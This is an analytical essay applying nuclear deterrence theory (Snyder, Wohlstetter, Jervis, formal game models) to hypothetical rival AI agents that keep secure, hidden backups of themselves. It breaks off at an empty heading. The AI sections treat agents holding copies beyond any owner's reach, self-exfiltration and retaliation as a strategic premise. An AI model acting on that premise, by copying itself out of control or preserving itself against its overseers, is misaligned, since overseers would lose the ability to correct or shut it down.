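# The stability-instability paradox and AI agents with secure backups

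## Background: deterrence, survivable forces and AI agents that can be restored

The stability-instability paradox is the claim, from the study of nuclear strategy, that when a stable balance makes all-out war between two rivals unlikely, lower-level conflict between them becomes more likely. The American political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1965 that the superpowers' safety from total war might invite smaller wars. A similar question arises for rival AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out actions in the world, such as buying goods, writing and running software, or dealing with other agents. Because an agent is software, it might be restored from a stored copy after an enemy destroyed the original, whereas a state cannot be restored this way after its cities are destroyed.

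### Deterrence and the second strike

Deterrence by threat of punishment discourages an attack by making the attacker expect unbearable harm in return. The defender does not need to be able to stop the bombers or missiles. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, gave the standard American statement of the requirement. In the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that the United States had to be able to inflict "unacceptable damage" on any aggressor "even after absorbing a surprise first strike". He called this ability assured destruction and added that it had to be credible, meaning that a potential attacker must believe both that the ability exists and that the other side would use it.

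In deterrence theory, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's means of retaliation before they can be used. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb such an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought many commentators in the 1950s were badly wrong to assume that any state with a few hydrogen bombs could automatically retaliate after an attack. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he discussed a journalist's remark that only a madman would attack, even if the Russians had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each and the Americans had ten bombs and ten obsolete bombers. The journalist was assuming that the ten bombs would reach their targets. Wohlstetter calculated that, even with the bombers at ten separate sites in very strong shelters, the chance of any one of them surviving the attack aimed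 at it would be about one in a million.

Survival is only one of the six hurdles Wohlstetter lists, and a retaliatory force has to clear them all. It has to be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, and it has to survive the attack. Someone then has to decide to retaliate and get the order through. The weapons have to reach enemy territory, penetrate its defences, and destroy their targets despite shelters and evacuation. If a weapon had an independent 80 per cent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles (an illustrative figure, not Wohlstetter's), it would have only about a one in three chance of destroying its target.

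The United States still has missiles both in fixed silos and on submarines. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists 400 Minuteman III missiles, 450 silos at bases in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, and 14 Ohio-class submarines. A silo is a strong concrete shelter, but it doesn't move, so an enemy can aim at it years in advance. An enemy has to find a submarine on patrol before aiming at it.

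McNamara's *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, written for the 1968 budget, compares the ten-year cost of each thousand pounds of missile payload bought with the cost of each thousand pounds that would survive a Soviet attack.

| Ten-year cost per thousand pounds of payload | Minuteman II (silo) | Polaris A-3 (submarine) |
|---|---|---|
| In the inventory | $4.5 million | $14.2 million |
| On alert and reliable | $6.2 million | $31.8 million |
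| Surviving a light Soviet attack | $6.9 million | $31.8 million |
| Surviving a heavy Soviet attack | $62.0 million | $31.8 million |

A silo missile costs much less than a submarine missile unless the silos come under serious attack, in which case each surviving silo missile costs about twice as much as a submarine missile. The cost per surviving submarine missile stays the same because the calculation assumes that the attacks hit land-based forces and that submarines already at sea lose nothing.

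Submarines also have a weakness, however, that is relevant to software. Wohlstetter pointed out that hidden and mobile forces have severe trouble with the third hurdle, communicating the order to retaliate, because an enemy can jam long-distance communications or destroy the centres that send the orders. A submarine that survives an attack but cannot receive orders is a weaker deterrent than its missiles suggest.

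### Mutual assured destruction

If both sides have a secure second strike, neither can start an all-out war without suffering ruin in return. Strategists call this condition mutual assured destruction. It removes the pressure to strike first in a crisis. If state A could disarm state B by attacking first, B would have a reason to fire its missiles before losing them, A would have a reason to fire before B did, and a war could begin that neither wanted. When both forces can survive an attack, neither side gains by firing early, so both can wait.

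This is the core of what writers on nuclear weapons mean by strategic stability, although they have never agreed on a definition. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on the economist Thomas Schelling's nuclear thought, describes the ideal as a situation in which neither side could eliminate the other's nuclear capability by attacking first, and it records long disputes over how easy that is to achieve. For the paradox, it is enough to define strategic stability narrowly, as a low chance that a conflict ends in all-out war, because neither side gains by striking first.

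Survivable forces protect a country's missiles but leave its people exposed. McNamara told the 1967 audience that 400 one-megaton weapons would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and he described the threat as one of suicide for the aggressor's whole society, not just its armed forces. Mutual assured destruction therefore requires each side to have a vulnerable society as well as a survivable force, since the other side would otherwise have nothing to punish.

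The threat of punishment does not always deter an attack, because deterrence is, as Wohlstetter put it, "a matter of comparative risks". The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, and Wohlstetter thought it possible that Soviet leaders would judge a surprise strike to be the smaller risk if they faced a disastrous defeat elsewhere or expected to be attacked themselves. A secure second strike makes all-out war a bad option, but leaders might still choose it if the alternatives looked worse.

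### Levels of conflict

The stability-instability paradox concerns how rivals move within the wide range of hostile behaviour between peace and all-out war. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn pictured this range as a ladder in his 1965 book *On Escalation*. According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), the ladder has 44 rungs and six thresholds, beginning with an "ostensible crisis" that neither side takes very seriously and ending in "spasm war", in which a nation fires everything it has. Prospect magazine describes the bottom three rungs as involving no violence, only diplomatic gestures and solemn declarations.

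Low-level conflict is hostile action that stays well short of all-out war. It includes sabotage, attacks through proxies, coercion, limited battles and probes, which test a rival's defences or reactions. Escalation is a move to a higher level of violence, and it can be deliberate or accidental.

Researchers often count such events using the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, a dataset covering 1816 to 2014. It defines a dispute as the threat, display or use of military force short of war by one state against another. This includes both a warning backed by troops and a deadly border clash, so the number of disputes can rise without a rise in bloodshed.

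No comparable scale exists for conflict between AI agents, but a rough one might start with an agent scanning a rival's servers for weaknesses. Higher up, the agent might steal passwords, corrupt data or cut off the rival's income. All-out war would be an attempt to destroy every copy of the rival or to seize everything the rival uses to act.

### What an AI agent consists of

"Destroying an AI agent" could mean several things, because an agent has several parts. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a machine-learning model plus whatever provides its basic functions, such as memory and scaffolding. Scaffolding is the ordinary program code that runs the model step by step and connects it to tools.

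The model itself is a file of weights, a very large set of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model responds to an input. The weights do nothing until a computer runs them, and many computers can run the same weights at the same time. Chan and colleagues call each running copy an instance, with its own tools, memory and history of interactions. Deleting an instance doesn't change the weights, much as closing a program doesn't delete it from the disk.

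Restoring a copy of the weights would only partly bring back the same agent. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) observe that weights may hold general knowledge and behavioural tendencies, while an external memory can hold a particular agent's experiences and decisions. They add that this division is not absolute, since further training can write new information into the weights.

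Some agents already in use, however, do keep their memory in a folder of text files, separate from the model's weights. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces the default instruction file of one such agent. The file contains the line "You wake up fresh each session", followed by instructions to read a description of who the agent is, a description of the user, and the agent's notes from today and yesterday. If an enemy deleted the folder but left the weights intact, the restored agent would be just as capable as before but would not know whom it had been fighting or what it had promised its allies. The file also contains an instruction to leave secrets out of the notes unless someone asks the agent to keep them, so even a complete copy of the folder might lack the passwords the agent needs.

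An agent also depends on things that no backup contains. It needs computers to run on, and it acts by sending commands to tools and online services that belong to other people. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents are not legal entities and that banks have to verify who their customers are, which ties an agent's accounts to a human or a company. Restoring the agent's weights does not restore money in such an account. If a bank freezes the account while the agent is down, it will still be frozen when the agent is restored.

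### Three meanings of "cannot be disarmed"

A secure backup is a stored copy of an AI agent that an enemy cannot find, destroy or alter, and from which the agent can be restored. Preventing alteration matters as much as the other two conditions, because a copy that the enemy had tampered with would bring back a different agent. The claim that an agent with such a backup "cannot be disarmed", which likens the backup to a missile submarine, can mean three different things.

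An AI agent can survive an attack in three senses. In the weakest sense, its weights survive, though they may sit on a disk in a vault with nobody running them. In a stronger sense, the agent can soon act again, which requires computers, electricity, network access, enough memory to resume its work, and somebody or something to start the restoration. In the strongest sense, the agent can still hurt its attacker. This retaliatory capacity depends on weapons, access or allies that outlast the attack, and on a target that the attacker cares about losing.

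An AI agent has the equivalent of a secure second strike only if it can still retaliate after an attack. In Wohlstetter's terms, preserved weights get an agent over the hurdle of survival but not the remaining ones. If an agent is restored a month later, after its servers have been seized and its accounts closed, it has survived but cannot punish anyone. A submarine that survives an attack, by contrast, still carries the missiles it needs to retaliate.

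These meanings can differ widely in current practice, since a retired model's weights can be safe while the model is not running. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, regularly retires old models and replaces them with new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. The document explains that Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to their number.

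Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, is a partial exception. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and the company gave it a newsletter for its essays, which staff review and post by hand. The company has not promised the same for every model. Opus 3 can still act within limits that people set, but this arrangement gives it no means of retaliation.

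These commitments also fall short of a secure backup. They protect weights against deletion by the company that owns them, and Anthropic's constitution for its models makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal duty to delete. The company keeps the copies and decides whether anyone runs them again. In the same constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to attempt to "self-exfiltrate", or copy itself out of the company's control. The question therefore assumes rival AI agents unlike today's systems, each with a hidden copy that no enemy can touch. The assumption is worth making because the nuclear argument starts from a similar one, that neither side can disarm the other. Its implications are less clear for AI agents, because a nuclear state hides its weapons and leaves its society exposed, whereas an AI agent's hidden copy may be the agent itself.

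If no attack can permanently destroy either of two rival AI agents, is all-out war between them less likely, and are probes, sabotage and limited battles more likely, as Snyder's argument would suggest? Does the answer depend on whether each agent can retaliate after an attack or only survive it?

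## Snyder's argument that safety from all-out war invites smaller wars

In his 1965 essay "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror", Snyder distinguished two ways in which rival states hold each other in check. The older is the balance of power, made up of armies, alliances and territory, and the newer is the balance of terror between nuclear forces. Snyder thought both now operated at once, so that a change in one could upset the other. Some of his contemporaries thought instead that the balance of terror had replaced the balance of power.

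Snyder wrote that the more stable the balance of terror, "the lower the stability of the overall balance at its lower ...". Later writers usually quote this sentence, and Kurita, in *Revisiting Strategic Stability*, calls Snyder's essay the most widely cited source for the paradox.

### The steps of the argument

Suppose two nuclear rivals both have a secure second strike, and one wants a city that the other holds. Snyder's condition was that neither side has a "full first-strike capability" and both know it. Under mutual assured destruction, then, neither will start an all-out war.

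A state can use a nuclear threat to deter a nuclear attack on itself or something lesser, such as the capture of the disputed city. Both threats are believable as long as the rival cannot retaliate. Once it can, only the threat against nuclear attack remains believable, because a state that has already lost its cities has little more to lose by retaliating, while a state that has lost one disputed city still has nearly everything to lose. Kurita describes a nuclear strike on the enemy's homeland in answer to a conventional (non-nuclear) attack as "tantamount to an act of suicide". Conflict below the nuclear level then comes close to what it would be if neither side had nuclear weapons.

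The side that wants the city can therefore try to take it by force, if it keeps the fighting small enough. Snyder wrote that both sides would be "less inhibited about initiating conventional war" than if the nuclear balance were unstable. He said the same about "the limited use of nuclear weapons", so his lower levels of violence include steps much higher on Kahn's ladder than "small war" suggests.

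Snyder compared a stable nuclear balance with an unstable one. Many later writers instead compare rivals that have nuclear weapons with the same rivals without them. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, treat the second comparison as the standard version of the paradox, and restate it as the hypothesis that pairs of nuclear states will have substantially more conventional conflict than they would have had without the weapons.

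The steps above don't show that small conflicts become more common than they would be without nuclear weapons. If nuclear threats merely stop covering small disputes, the amount of small conflict should only return to that level. Explaining a rise above it requires the further premise that the nuclear stalemate makes small wars safer than they used to be. A state that seizes a city risks a total conventional war ending in its own defeat and occupation, but nuclear weapons give it some protection against that outcome. Michael Krepon, a co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute that works on nuclear risks, called this protection an "insurance policy" in *The Stability-Instability Paradox* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010) and thought it gave both superpowers ample room for proxy wars and provocation.

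### Snyder's opposite hypothesis

Snyder was more careful than many who cite him. He introduced the paradox as a point "often made in the strategic literature", but added that "one could argue precisely the opposite". Krepon had praised the essay, like nearly everyone else in the field, but he admits in the same Arms Control Wonk piece that he discovered the second remark only later, when he went back to the original.

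The opposite hypothesis is that fear of gradual escalation also deters small attacks. With neither side able to win by striking first, a war over the city probably wouldn't begin with a massive nuclear exchange, but it could escalate to one in stages, with a counter-attack, then reinforcements, then a few nuclear weapons on the battlefield, then more of them. A leader who looks ahead to the later stages has a reason not to begin. If most leaders think like this, a stable nuclear balance makes smaller conflicts less likely too, so there is no paradox.

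Both hypotheses assume the same weapons and the same horror of all-out war, but they differ over how likely leaders think a small war is to grow. If leaders put the chance near zero, a stable balance invites small attacks, but if they think it is substantial, they will mostly leave the city alone. We cannot infer which belief they hold from both sides' ability to retaliate.

### Forerunners

The British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart made most of the argument in 1954. To the extent that the hydrogen bomb made full-scale war less likely, he wrote, it "increases the possibility of limited war pursued by widespread local aggression". Krepon, in *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, says that this view was widely held. In the same year, the Eisenhower administration announced its policy of massive retaliation, which threatened nuclear strikes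 on the Soviet homeland even in response to non-nuclear aggression. According to Krepon, one purpose of the policy was to warn the Soviet Union against the kind of local aggression Liddell Hart described. The public threat did not last long, because the Soviet Union could also retaliate massively and might call the American bluff.

Some people who believed in the nuclear stalemate did not find it worrying. Wohlstetter quotes the British physicist P. M. S. Blackett, who reasoned that if strategic air power had abolished global war, the West's urgent problem was to work out "how little effort must be put into it" to keep global war abolished. Blackett shared Liddell Hart's premise but asked how to save money, while Liddell Hart asked what the Soviet Union might do once global war was ruled out.

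Henry Kissinger also wrote on the subject in 1957, as Bailo and Goldsmith note. Snyder approached it in his 1961 book *Deterrence and Defense*, before his famous essay. If the Americans relied on massive retaliation alone, he wrote, the Soviets probably saw "a range of minor ventures which they can undertake with impunity", even though there was objectively some probability of retaliation. Snyder's challenger only has to believe that the risk is small compared with the prize.

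### Jervis's objection

Writers cite Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, both for the paradox and for the best-known objection to it. In his 1984 book *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, Jervis stated the paradox in general terms, in a passage Krepon quotes. He wrote that the more stable the balance is against total nuclear war, the "less stable at lower levels of violence" it becomes. Bailo and Goldsmith point out that more than a hundred pages later, Jervis concluded that a stable nuclear balance does not make the conventional level less stable, because the challenger could not be sure that "the situation would remain under control".

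Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that levels of violence are not "hermetically sealed off from each other", because nobody can be certain where shooting will stop once it starts. If they were, he thinks, two states with secure nuclear forces could not credibly threaten all-out war over a limited provocation, and he grants that this conclusion seems "intuitively obvious". Schelling called the kind of pressure this uncertainty creates "the threat that leaves something to chance".

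A leader cannot credibly promise to destroy both countries if the rival takes one city. The leader can credibly send troops to the city, however, because that is a limited act that a sensible government might carry out. Everyone involved knows that the troops might clash with the enemy, that an officer might exceed orders and that the fighting might spread into all-out war. Suppose, for illustration, that all-out war would be a thousand times as bad as gaining the city would be good. A 1 per cent chance of all-out war would then outweigh the city ten times over.

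Jervis cites a case of lost control from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when a local Soviet officer ordered an American U-2 spy plane shot down against Moscow's wishes. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, he also argues that a conventional war has to last a long time to do enormous damage, so leaders can negotiate or make concessions once the losses become intolerable. A nuclear war could do that damage in days or even hours, so nobody who starts a small war between nuclear powers can count on having time to stop it.

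This objection is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that small wars will reliably stay small, but it does not prove that small attacks will fail. As Jervis says, both sides face the risk of escalation. If the challenger occupies the city overnight and then sits still, the defender has to take the next dangerous step, and may decide that the city isn't worth it. Jervis also calls the possibility of rapid escalation "significant, although impossible to quantify", so his argument is unlikely to persuade a reader who thinks it insignificant.

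### The premises

Snyder's argument requires more than two secure nuclear forces. Both sides must also believe that fighting will stay short of all-out war, and one side must be dissatisfied with the status quo and have usable means of changing it without starting one.

The ceiling is a level of violence that both sides expect the conflict to stay under. Kapur stresses in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* that the paradox depends on how likely decision-makers think a conventional war is to turn nuclear, and that their perceptions may change. A challenger who doubts the ceiling is in the position Jervis describes and will probably hold back. The worst case is when only the challenger believes in the ceiling, because the challenger then attacks expecting a small war and the defender responds as though a large one had begun.

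Safety from all-out war doesn't give anyone a reason to fight, so Snyder's argument applies only if at least one of the rivals is dissatisfied and wants to change existing boundaries. Theorists call such a state "revisionist" and one that wants to keep the boundaries a "status quo" state. Britain and France are both nuclear powers, and Bailo and Goldsmith's data show no conflict between them in 51 years.

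That revisionist side must also be able to gain something by fighting at the lower level, and must expect to keep it. Kapur draws an important consequence from this. If the Soviet Union had been weaker than NATO in conventional forces, a belief that war would stay conventional would not have encouraged it to attack, since it would probably have lost. Nor would the same belief have done much to encourage a stronger NATO, which on Kapur's account wanted to contain Soviet power and had no wish to seize territory in the East. The familiar version of the paradox therefore requires the dissatisfied side to be the stronger one below the ceiling. (Kapur argues that a weak revisionist, such as Pakistan, relies on the danger of nuclear escalation and not on its absence.)

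These conditions vary from place to place, even among rivals that can all retaliate. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) finds that a limited conventional war is more likely in maritime East Asia today than a land war was in Cold War Europe.

### NATO's problem

Western strategists thought all of these conditions might hold at once in Europe. NATO feared that the Soviet Union wanted to push further west, and believed Soviet forces were much stronger on land. According to Kapur, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, while the Soviet Union had 28 to 30 in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in its own western territory. On paper, that is a Soviet advantage of at least three and a half to one. The US government estimated that Soviet forces could quickly capture most of Western Europe.

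Several analysts later argued, mostly in the 1980s, that such comparisons made the Soviet army look stronger than it was. Because NATO planned on what it believed at the time, their argument matters less for understanding NATO's policy than for judging whether Soviet leaders were ever tempted to attack.

American nuclear weapons had made up for the missing divisions as long as the Soviet Union could do little to retaliate against the United States. As Soviet nuclear power grew, the shortage of divisions became a problem again. A president might fight a nuclear war to defend the United States, but would be very unlikely to risk the destruction of American cities to save France or West Germany. Kapur notes that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev explicitly used this reasoning when he threatened action against Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

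A stable balance between the superpowers did not satisfy everyone, because the United States also relied on nuclear threats to protect its allies, a policy strategists call extended deterrence. Kurita reports that near the end of the Cold War, Wohlstetter and Stephen Prowse complained that people discussing strategic stability usually considered only the United States and the Soviet Union, and so ignored the difficulty of deterring an attack on Western Europe. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Jervis quotes, went further and wrote that Americans could not accept stability that ruled out "first use of strategic nuclear weapons".

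### Coupling

One solution was coupling, which means deliberately linking small conflicts to the risk of a large one, so that this risk deters the small conflicts too. If the Soviet Union might attack because it was confident that a European war would stay conventional, NATO could try to destroy that confidence.

American ground troops in Europe served this purpose. They were there to fight, but Kapur describes their main role in this respect as a trip-wire. An invading army would run into them almost at once, which would automatically bring the United States into the war. Tactical nuclear weapons, intended for use on or near the battlefield, worked in a similar way. Either the invaders would attack these weapons or NATO would use them, and in both cases American nuclear forces would already be involved. Both measures deliberately created the danger Jervis describes by making a war more likely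 to get out of hand, and neither depended on a president's willingness to choose national suicide deliberately.

The United States also tried to make the deliberate use of nuclear weapons less absurd. Its plans for "limited nuclear options" involved striking a restricted set of Soviet targets and sparing others that the Soviets valued, so that the Soviet Union would still have something to lose if it replied with everything it had. Counterforce weapons, which aim at the enemy's nuclear forces instead of its cities, were supposed to reduce the damage that Soviet retaliation could do, though many analysts doubted that they would.

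Counterforce fits badly with the other measures. Trip-wire troops leave both sides' second strikes intact and make their use more likely. An effective counterforce capability would take the Soviet second strike away. That would make the American threat more believable, but it would also undo the first step of Snyder's argument and bring back the temptation to fire early. Kurita reports that the Soviet Union read the American moves as preparation for a first strike and sought stronger counterforce weapons and defences of its own.

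Western strategists never agreed on how much of this NATO needed. Kurita, following the political scientist Charles Glaser, describes a damage limitation school, which wanted to escape mutual vulnerability through counterforce and missile defence, and a military denial school, which accepted vulnerability but wanted to be able to fight and win a limited nuclear war. The punitive retaliation school thought no special measures were necessary, because even a slight risk of all-out war, which might come about without either side wanting it, would deter a Soviet invasion. This view is close to Snyder's opposite hypothesis, and it implied that the nuclear arsenal could stay more or less as it was.

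Coupling makes small wars less likely by making them more dangerous when they happen. An essay in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military affairs, describes analysts who accepted this danger because they saw instability as "a force for peace". They argued that leaders with no fear of escalation would be readier to use force. Schelling, who had done as much as anyone to develop the idea of strategic stability, was still asking in 2013 whether it was "always, usually, or seldom, a good thing".

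### Conventional defence

NATO could also try to build conventional forces strong enough to stop an invasion. If Soviet divisions could not take and hold West Germany, Soviet leaders would have nothing to gain from invading, even if they expected the war to stay conventional. It would then hardly matter whether they believed the American nuclear threat.

Strategists call this deterrence by denial, in which the defender persuades the attacker that the attack will fail. It is much more credible than a threat of all-out nuclear war because armies normally fight back against invaders, and doing so doesn't require a president to choose national suicide. Bailo and Goldsmith find both remedies, a stronger conventional deterrent and a greater emphasis on tactical nuclear weapons, in the Cold War debates about the paradox, and they trace the second to Snyder's essay.

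The remedies partly conflict. Strong conventional forces might suggest to Soviet leaders that NATO intended to fight without nuclear weapons, which would restore the limit on escalation that coupling was meant to remove. Weak forces would make the trip-wire more convincing, but NATO would be defeated sooner if deterrence failed. A state also cannot assume that more nuclear risk always lets it manage with a smaller army. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram finds, using a mathematical model of deterrence, that the risk of accidental nuclear escalation may require larger conventional forces.

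The Soviet-led alliance never invaded Western Europe. Kapur does not count this against the paradox, and thinks it suggests that NATO's efforts to raise the risk of escalation worked. Kurita is more cautious, and notes that scholars still disagree about why no invasion came and whether the Soviet Union even wanted to change the status quo. If it did not, one of the paradox's premises did not hold, and the long peace in Europe is weak evidence both for the paradox and for the effectiveness of NATO's measures against it.

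## Formal models of limited war under the risk of catastrophe

A challenger considering a small war against a nuclear power has to weigh what the war might gain against the chance that it ends in catastrophe. Snyder's paradox and Jervis's objection both depend on the result of this comparison. Political scientists have since modeled the problem as a game by listing the players, the moves open to each, and each player's payoff from every outcome. They then look for an equilibrium, a set of plans in which no player could do better by changing only their own. A game shows which assumptions produce the paradox, though it can't show that leaders really think this way, and small changes in those assumptions matter a great deal.

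### Kroenig and Trager: all-out war as a choice

Like Snyder, the political scientists Kroenig and Trager (2015), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, compare secure with insecure nuclear forces rather than rivals with and without nuclear weapons. The paper is an October 2015 draft marked "Please do not cite without permission", so a later version may differ.

In their game, two states share something worth 1, such as a disputed province. State 1 holds a share q and State 2 holds the rest, 1 − q. Chance sets the losses each would suffer in a conventional war, c₁ and c₂, and both states learn both figures. State 1 can then attack with conventional forces. If it doesn't, State 2 can, and if neither attacks, they keep what they have. Once either has attacked, both states simultaneously decide whether to launch a nuclear strike.

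When neither state launches, the war stays conventional and the winner takes the whole province. State 1 wins with probability p, so it expects p − c₁, while State 2 expects 1 − p − c₂. When State 1 alone launches, it wins with probability b₁ and expects b₁ − N(1 − b₁), where N is the cost of nuclear war. The term N(1 − b₁) shrinks as b₁ rises because a more successful first strike leaves the victim fewer weapons to retaliate with. Success depends on whether the victim can retaliate, not whether it survives, so b₁ could be close to 1 against an AI agent that had a backup but no means of hitting back. State 2 has a corresponding b₂. When both launch, each does worse than under the status quo but better than if it had let the other fire first.

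The result depends on that last assumption. If State 1 could destroy nearly all of State 2's missiles, both states would be under pressure to strike first during a conventional war, a pressure that mutual assured destruction removes. Both would foresee this, so neither would start the war. A war can stay conventional only if each state prefers it to striking first, which for State 1 means that p − c₁ must be at least b₁ − N(1 − b₁). If State 1 is the dissatisfied side, it attacks when both states prefer conventional war to striking first and it also prefers conventional war to the status quo, which means that c₁ is less than p − q.

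An example with invented numbers shows the effect. State 1 holds half the province (q = 0.5) but would win a conventional war 70 per cent of the time (p = 0.7). Each state's war cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and N is 10, ten times the value of the province. State 2's own first strike would succeed with probability b₂ = 0.55, which is far too low for it to choose to strike first. The table gives the results as State 2 makes its weapons harder to destroy.

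| Chance that State 1's first strike succeeds (b₁) | State 1's payoff from striking first | War cost up to which State 1 prefers conventional war to striking first | Chance of conventional war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.78 | none | 0% |
| 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 14% |
| 0.55 | −3.95 | any | 20% |

In the last row, both sides have a first-strike success of 0.55. This is close to perfect stability, because when b₁ and b₂ add up to 1 in this game, it makes no difference who fires first. The chance of conventional war has risen from zero to 20 per cent, as Snyder's argument implies.

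The whole rise, however, takes place within a very narrow range. Conventional war is impossible while b₁ is above about 97.3 per cent, and it reaches its maximum once b₁ falls to about 95.5 per cent. Further improvements to State 2's forces then have no effect on State 1, which attacks whenever its losses would be small enough to make the war worth fighting. If the loss from nuclear war were a thousand times the value of the province, the whole rise would occur between 99.97 and 99.95 per cent. The game therefore supports a threshold effect rather than a gradual one, so building more submarines would not lead two states that already have some safely at sea to fight more small wars.

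The peace in the top rows also depends on a rule of the game that allows nuclear strikes only after a conventional war has begun, when State 2 is deciding whether to launch as well. With b₁ at 0.96, State 1 expects 0.56 from a nuclear first strike and only 0.5 from the status quo, so without that rule it would do best to launch a surprise strike. A real State 1 in that position would be dangerous however rare conventional war was. Changing the numbers doesn't remove the problem, because in Kroenig and Trager's equations State 1's first-strike ability begins to discourage it from conventional war at exactly the point where an unanswered surprise strike becomes better for it than the status quo.

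State 2's first-strike ability doesn't raise the same difficulty, because a state that is losing a conventional war might prefer a bad nuclear war to a worse defeat while still much preferring the status quo to either. If b₁ stays at 0.55 and b₂ is 0.9, State 2 expects −0.1 from striking first. That is far less than the 0.5 it has now but more than it expects from a destructive conventional war, and the chance of conventional war falls from 20 to 8 per cent. NATO's advocates of counterforce weapons hoped for a similar situation, in which the defender's nuclear threat was believable because carrying it out might be better than losing on the ground.

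Kroenig and Trager mention a variant in which State 1, the aggressor, has a large nuclear advantage and State 2 makes concessions to avoid war. Conventional war becomes rarer in this variant too, but only because State 1 gets what it wanted without fighting.

The paradox also depends on what each side expects of the other. In another equilibrium of the game, each state expects its rival to launch as soon as anyone attacks, and would therefore launch too. As a result, nobody attacks, however secure the weapons are. Kroenig and Trager set this equilibrium aside because nuclear powers have had many low-level conflicts with one another. That is a reasonable ground for choosing between the two equilibria, but it means that secure forces lead to small wars only if both sides already expect restraint. Snyder's argument needed the same belief in a ceiling, and it is an assumption of the game.

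### Powell: the trade-off between power and risk

Kroenig and Trager's game excludes accidental nuclear war, but Robert Powell's model in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) allows for it. Brinkmanship means pressing a rival by raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. In the usual accounts, the side willing to run more risk gets its way, and army size hardly matters. Powell thought theorists had mostly assumed this, and that it didn't fit crises in which leaders had apparently faced a trade-off between power and risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025), an article on conventional force in nuclear crises, describes the trade-off as a dilemma for the challenger, because anything it does to pressure its rival also makes escalation more likely.

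Powell's model has two players, a challenger and a defender. According to Schram's *Appendix for "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025), the challenger first chooses how much force to commit, which determines p, its chance of winning the conventional fight. The defender then sets r(p), the chance that the fight ends in a nuclear exchange. Each side gains from winning the prize or keeping it, and loses heavily from an exchange. The challenger is unsure of the defender's resolve, meaning how much risk the defender would accept to keep the prize.

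A much simpler version of the challenger's problem in Powell's model leaves out this uncertainty and the defender's choice. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and disaster is worth −10, so the challenger maximises p − 10r, where p is its chance of winning and r is the risk of disaster. Suppose also that r = sp², where a larger s means that the risk climbs more steeply as the challenger commits more force. If s is 0.05, the challenger does best to commit all its force and win for certain, at a 5 per cent risk of disaster. If s is 0.1, it does best to commit enough force for a 50 per cent chance of winning, at a 2.5 per cent risk. If s is 0.2, it does best with a 25 per cent chance of winning and a 1.25 per cent risk.

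Powell derives the stability-instability paradox from this trade-off, and calls the nuclear balance less stable when the trade-off is sharper. When the balance is less stable, a challenger who would otherwise have sent an army sends a raiding party instead, so large conflicts become less likely and small ones more likely.

This result seems to reverse Snyder's claim that a more stable nuclear balance leads to more conflict at lower levels, largely because Snyder and Powell differ on what counts as a low level. Snyder's lower levels included full conventional war, which is near the top of Powell's range. Both arguments imply that a stable nuclear balance makes large conventional wars more likely. They disagree about raids and probes. Snyder's reasoning also implies more of these under a stable balance, but in Powell's game they become more common when the balance is unstable. Anyone who cites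 Powell in support of the paradox ought to say which kind of conflict they mean.

Powell's main result is that the challenger commits less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. This makes sense because each extra division would let a resolved defender threaten a greater risk of catastrophe.

The same trade-off can also help a weak state that cares a great deal about the prize. Suppose a strong state could recover a strip of border land by mobilising its whole army, at a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. If it considers nuclear war a hundred times as bad as losing the strip, the expected loss from mobilising is twice the strip's value, so it won't mobilise. Its weaker neighbour wants the strip more, and considers nuclear war only twenty times as bad as doing without it. For the neighbour, the same 2 per cent risk is an expected loss of less than half the strip's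 value. It can start a small fight because the strong state won't escalate to a big one. If full mobilisation carried a risk of only 0.1 per cent, the strong state would mobilise, and the neighbour would probably have left the strip alone.

Kroenig and Trager concede that when nuclear war comes about by chance, instability may stop the stronger army from pressing its advantage and so make conflict more attractive to the weaker one. They expect such cases to be the exception, but because they find their own account of escalation more plausible, which is the point in dispute. Unlike Snyder's challenger, who attacks because escalation is unlikely, the weaker side here attacks because escalation is likely enough to frighten its opponent. Wise points out in a student thesis, *Brinksmanship in the Kargil Heights*, that writers on the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan have used the name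 "stability-instability paradox" for both.

Schram objects to two of Powell's assumptions. The first is that a defender can raise the risk of nuclear war publicly and credibly, for instance by putting its forces on higher alert. The rival has reason to doubt such an announcement, because the defender would like it to believe that it had done something dangerous even when it hadn't. The second is that the defender can raise the risk without changing who would win the conventional fight. NATO's trip-wire troops in West Berlin raised the risk, but they could also fight in a conventional war.

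### Schram: the danger of long wars

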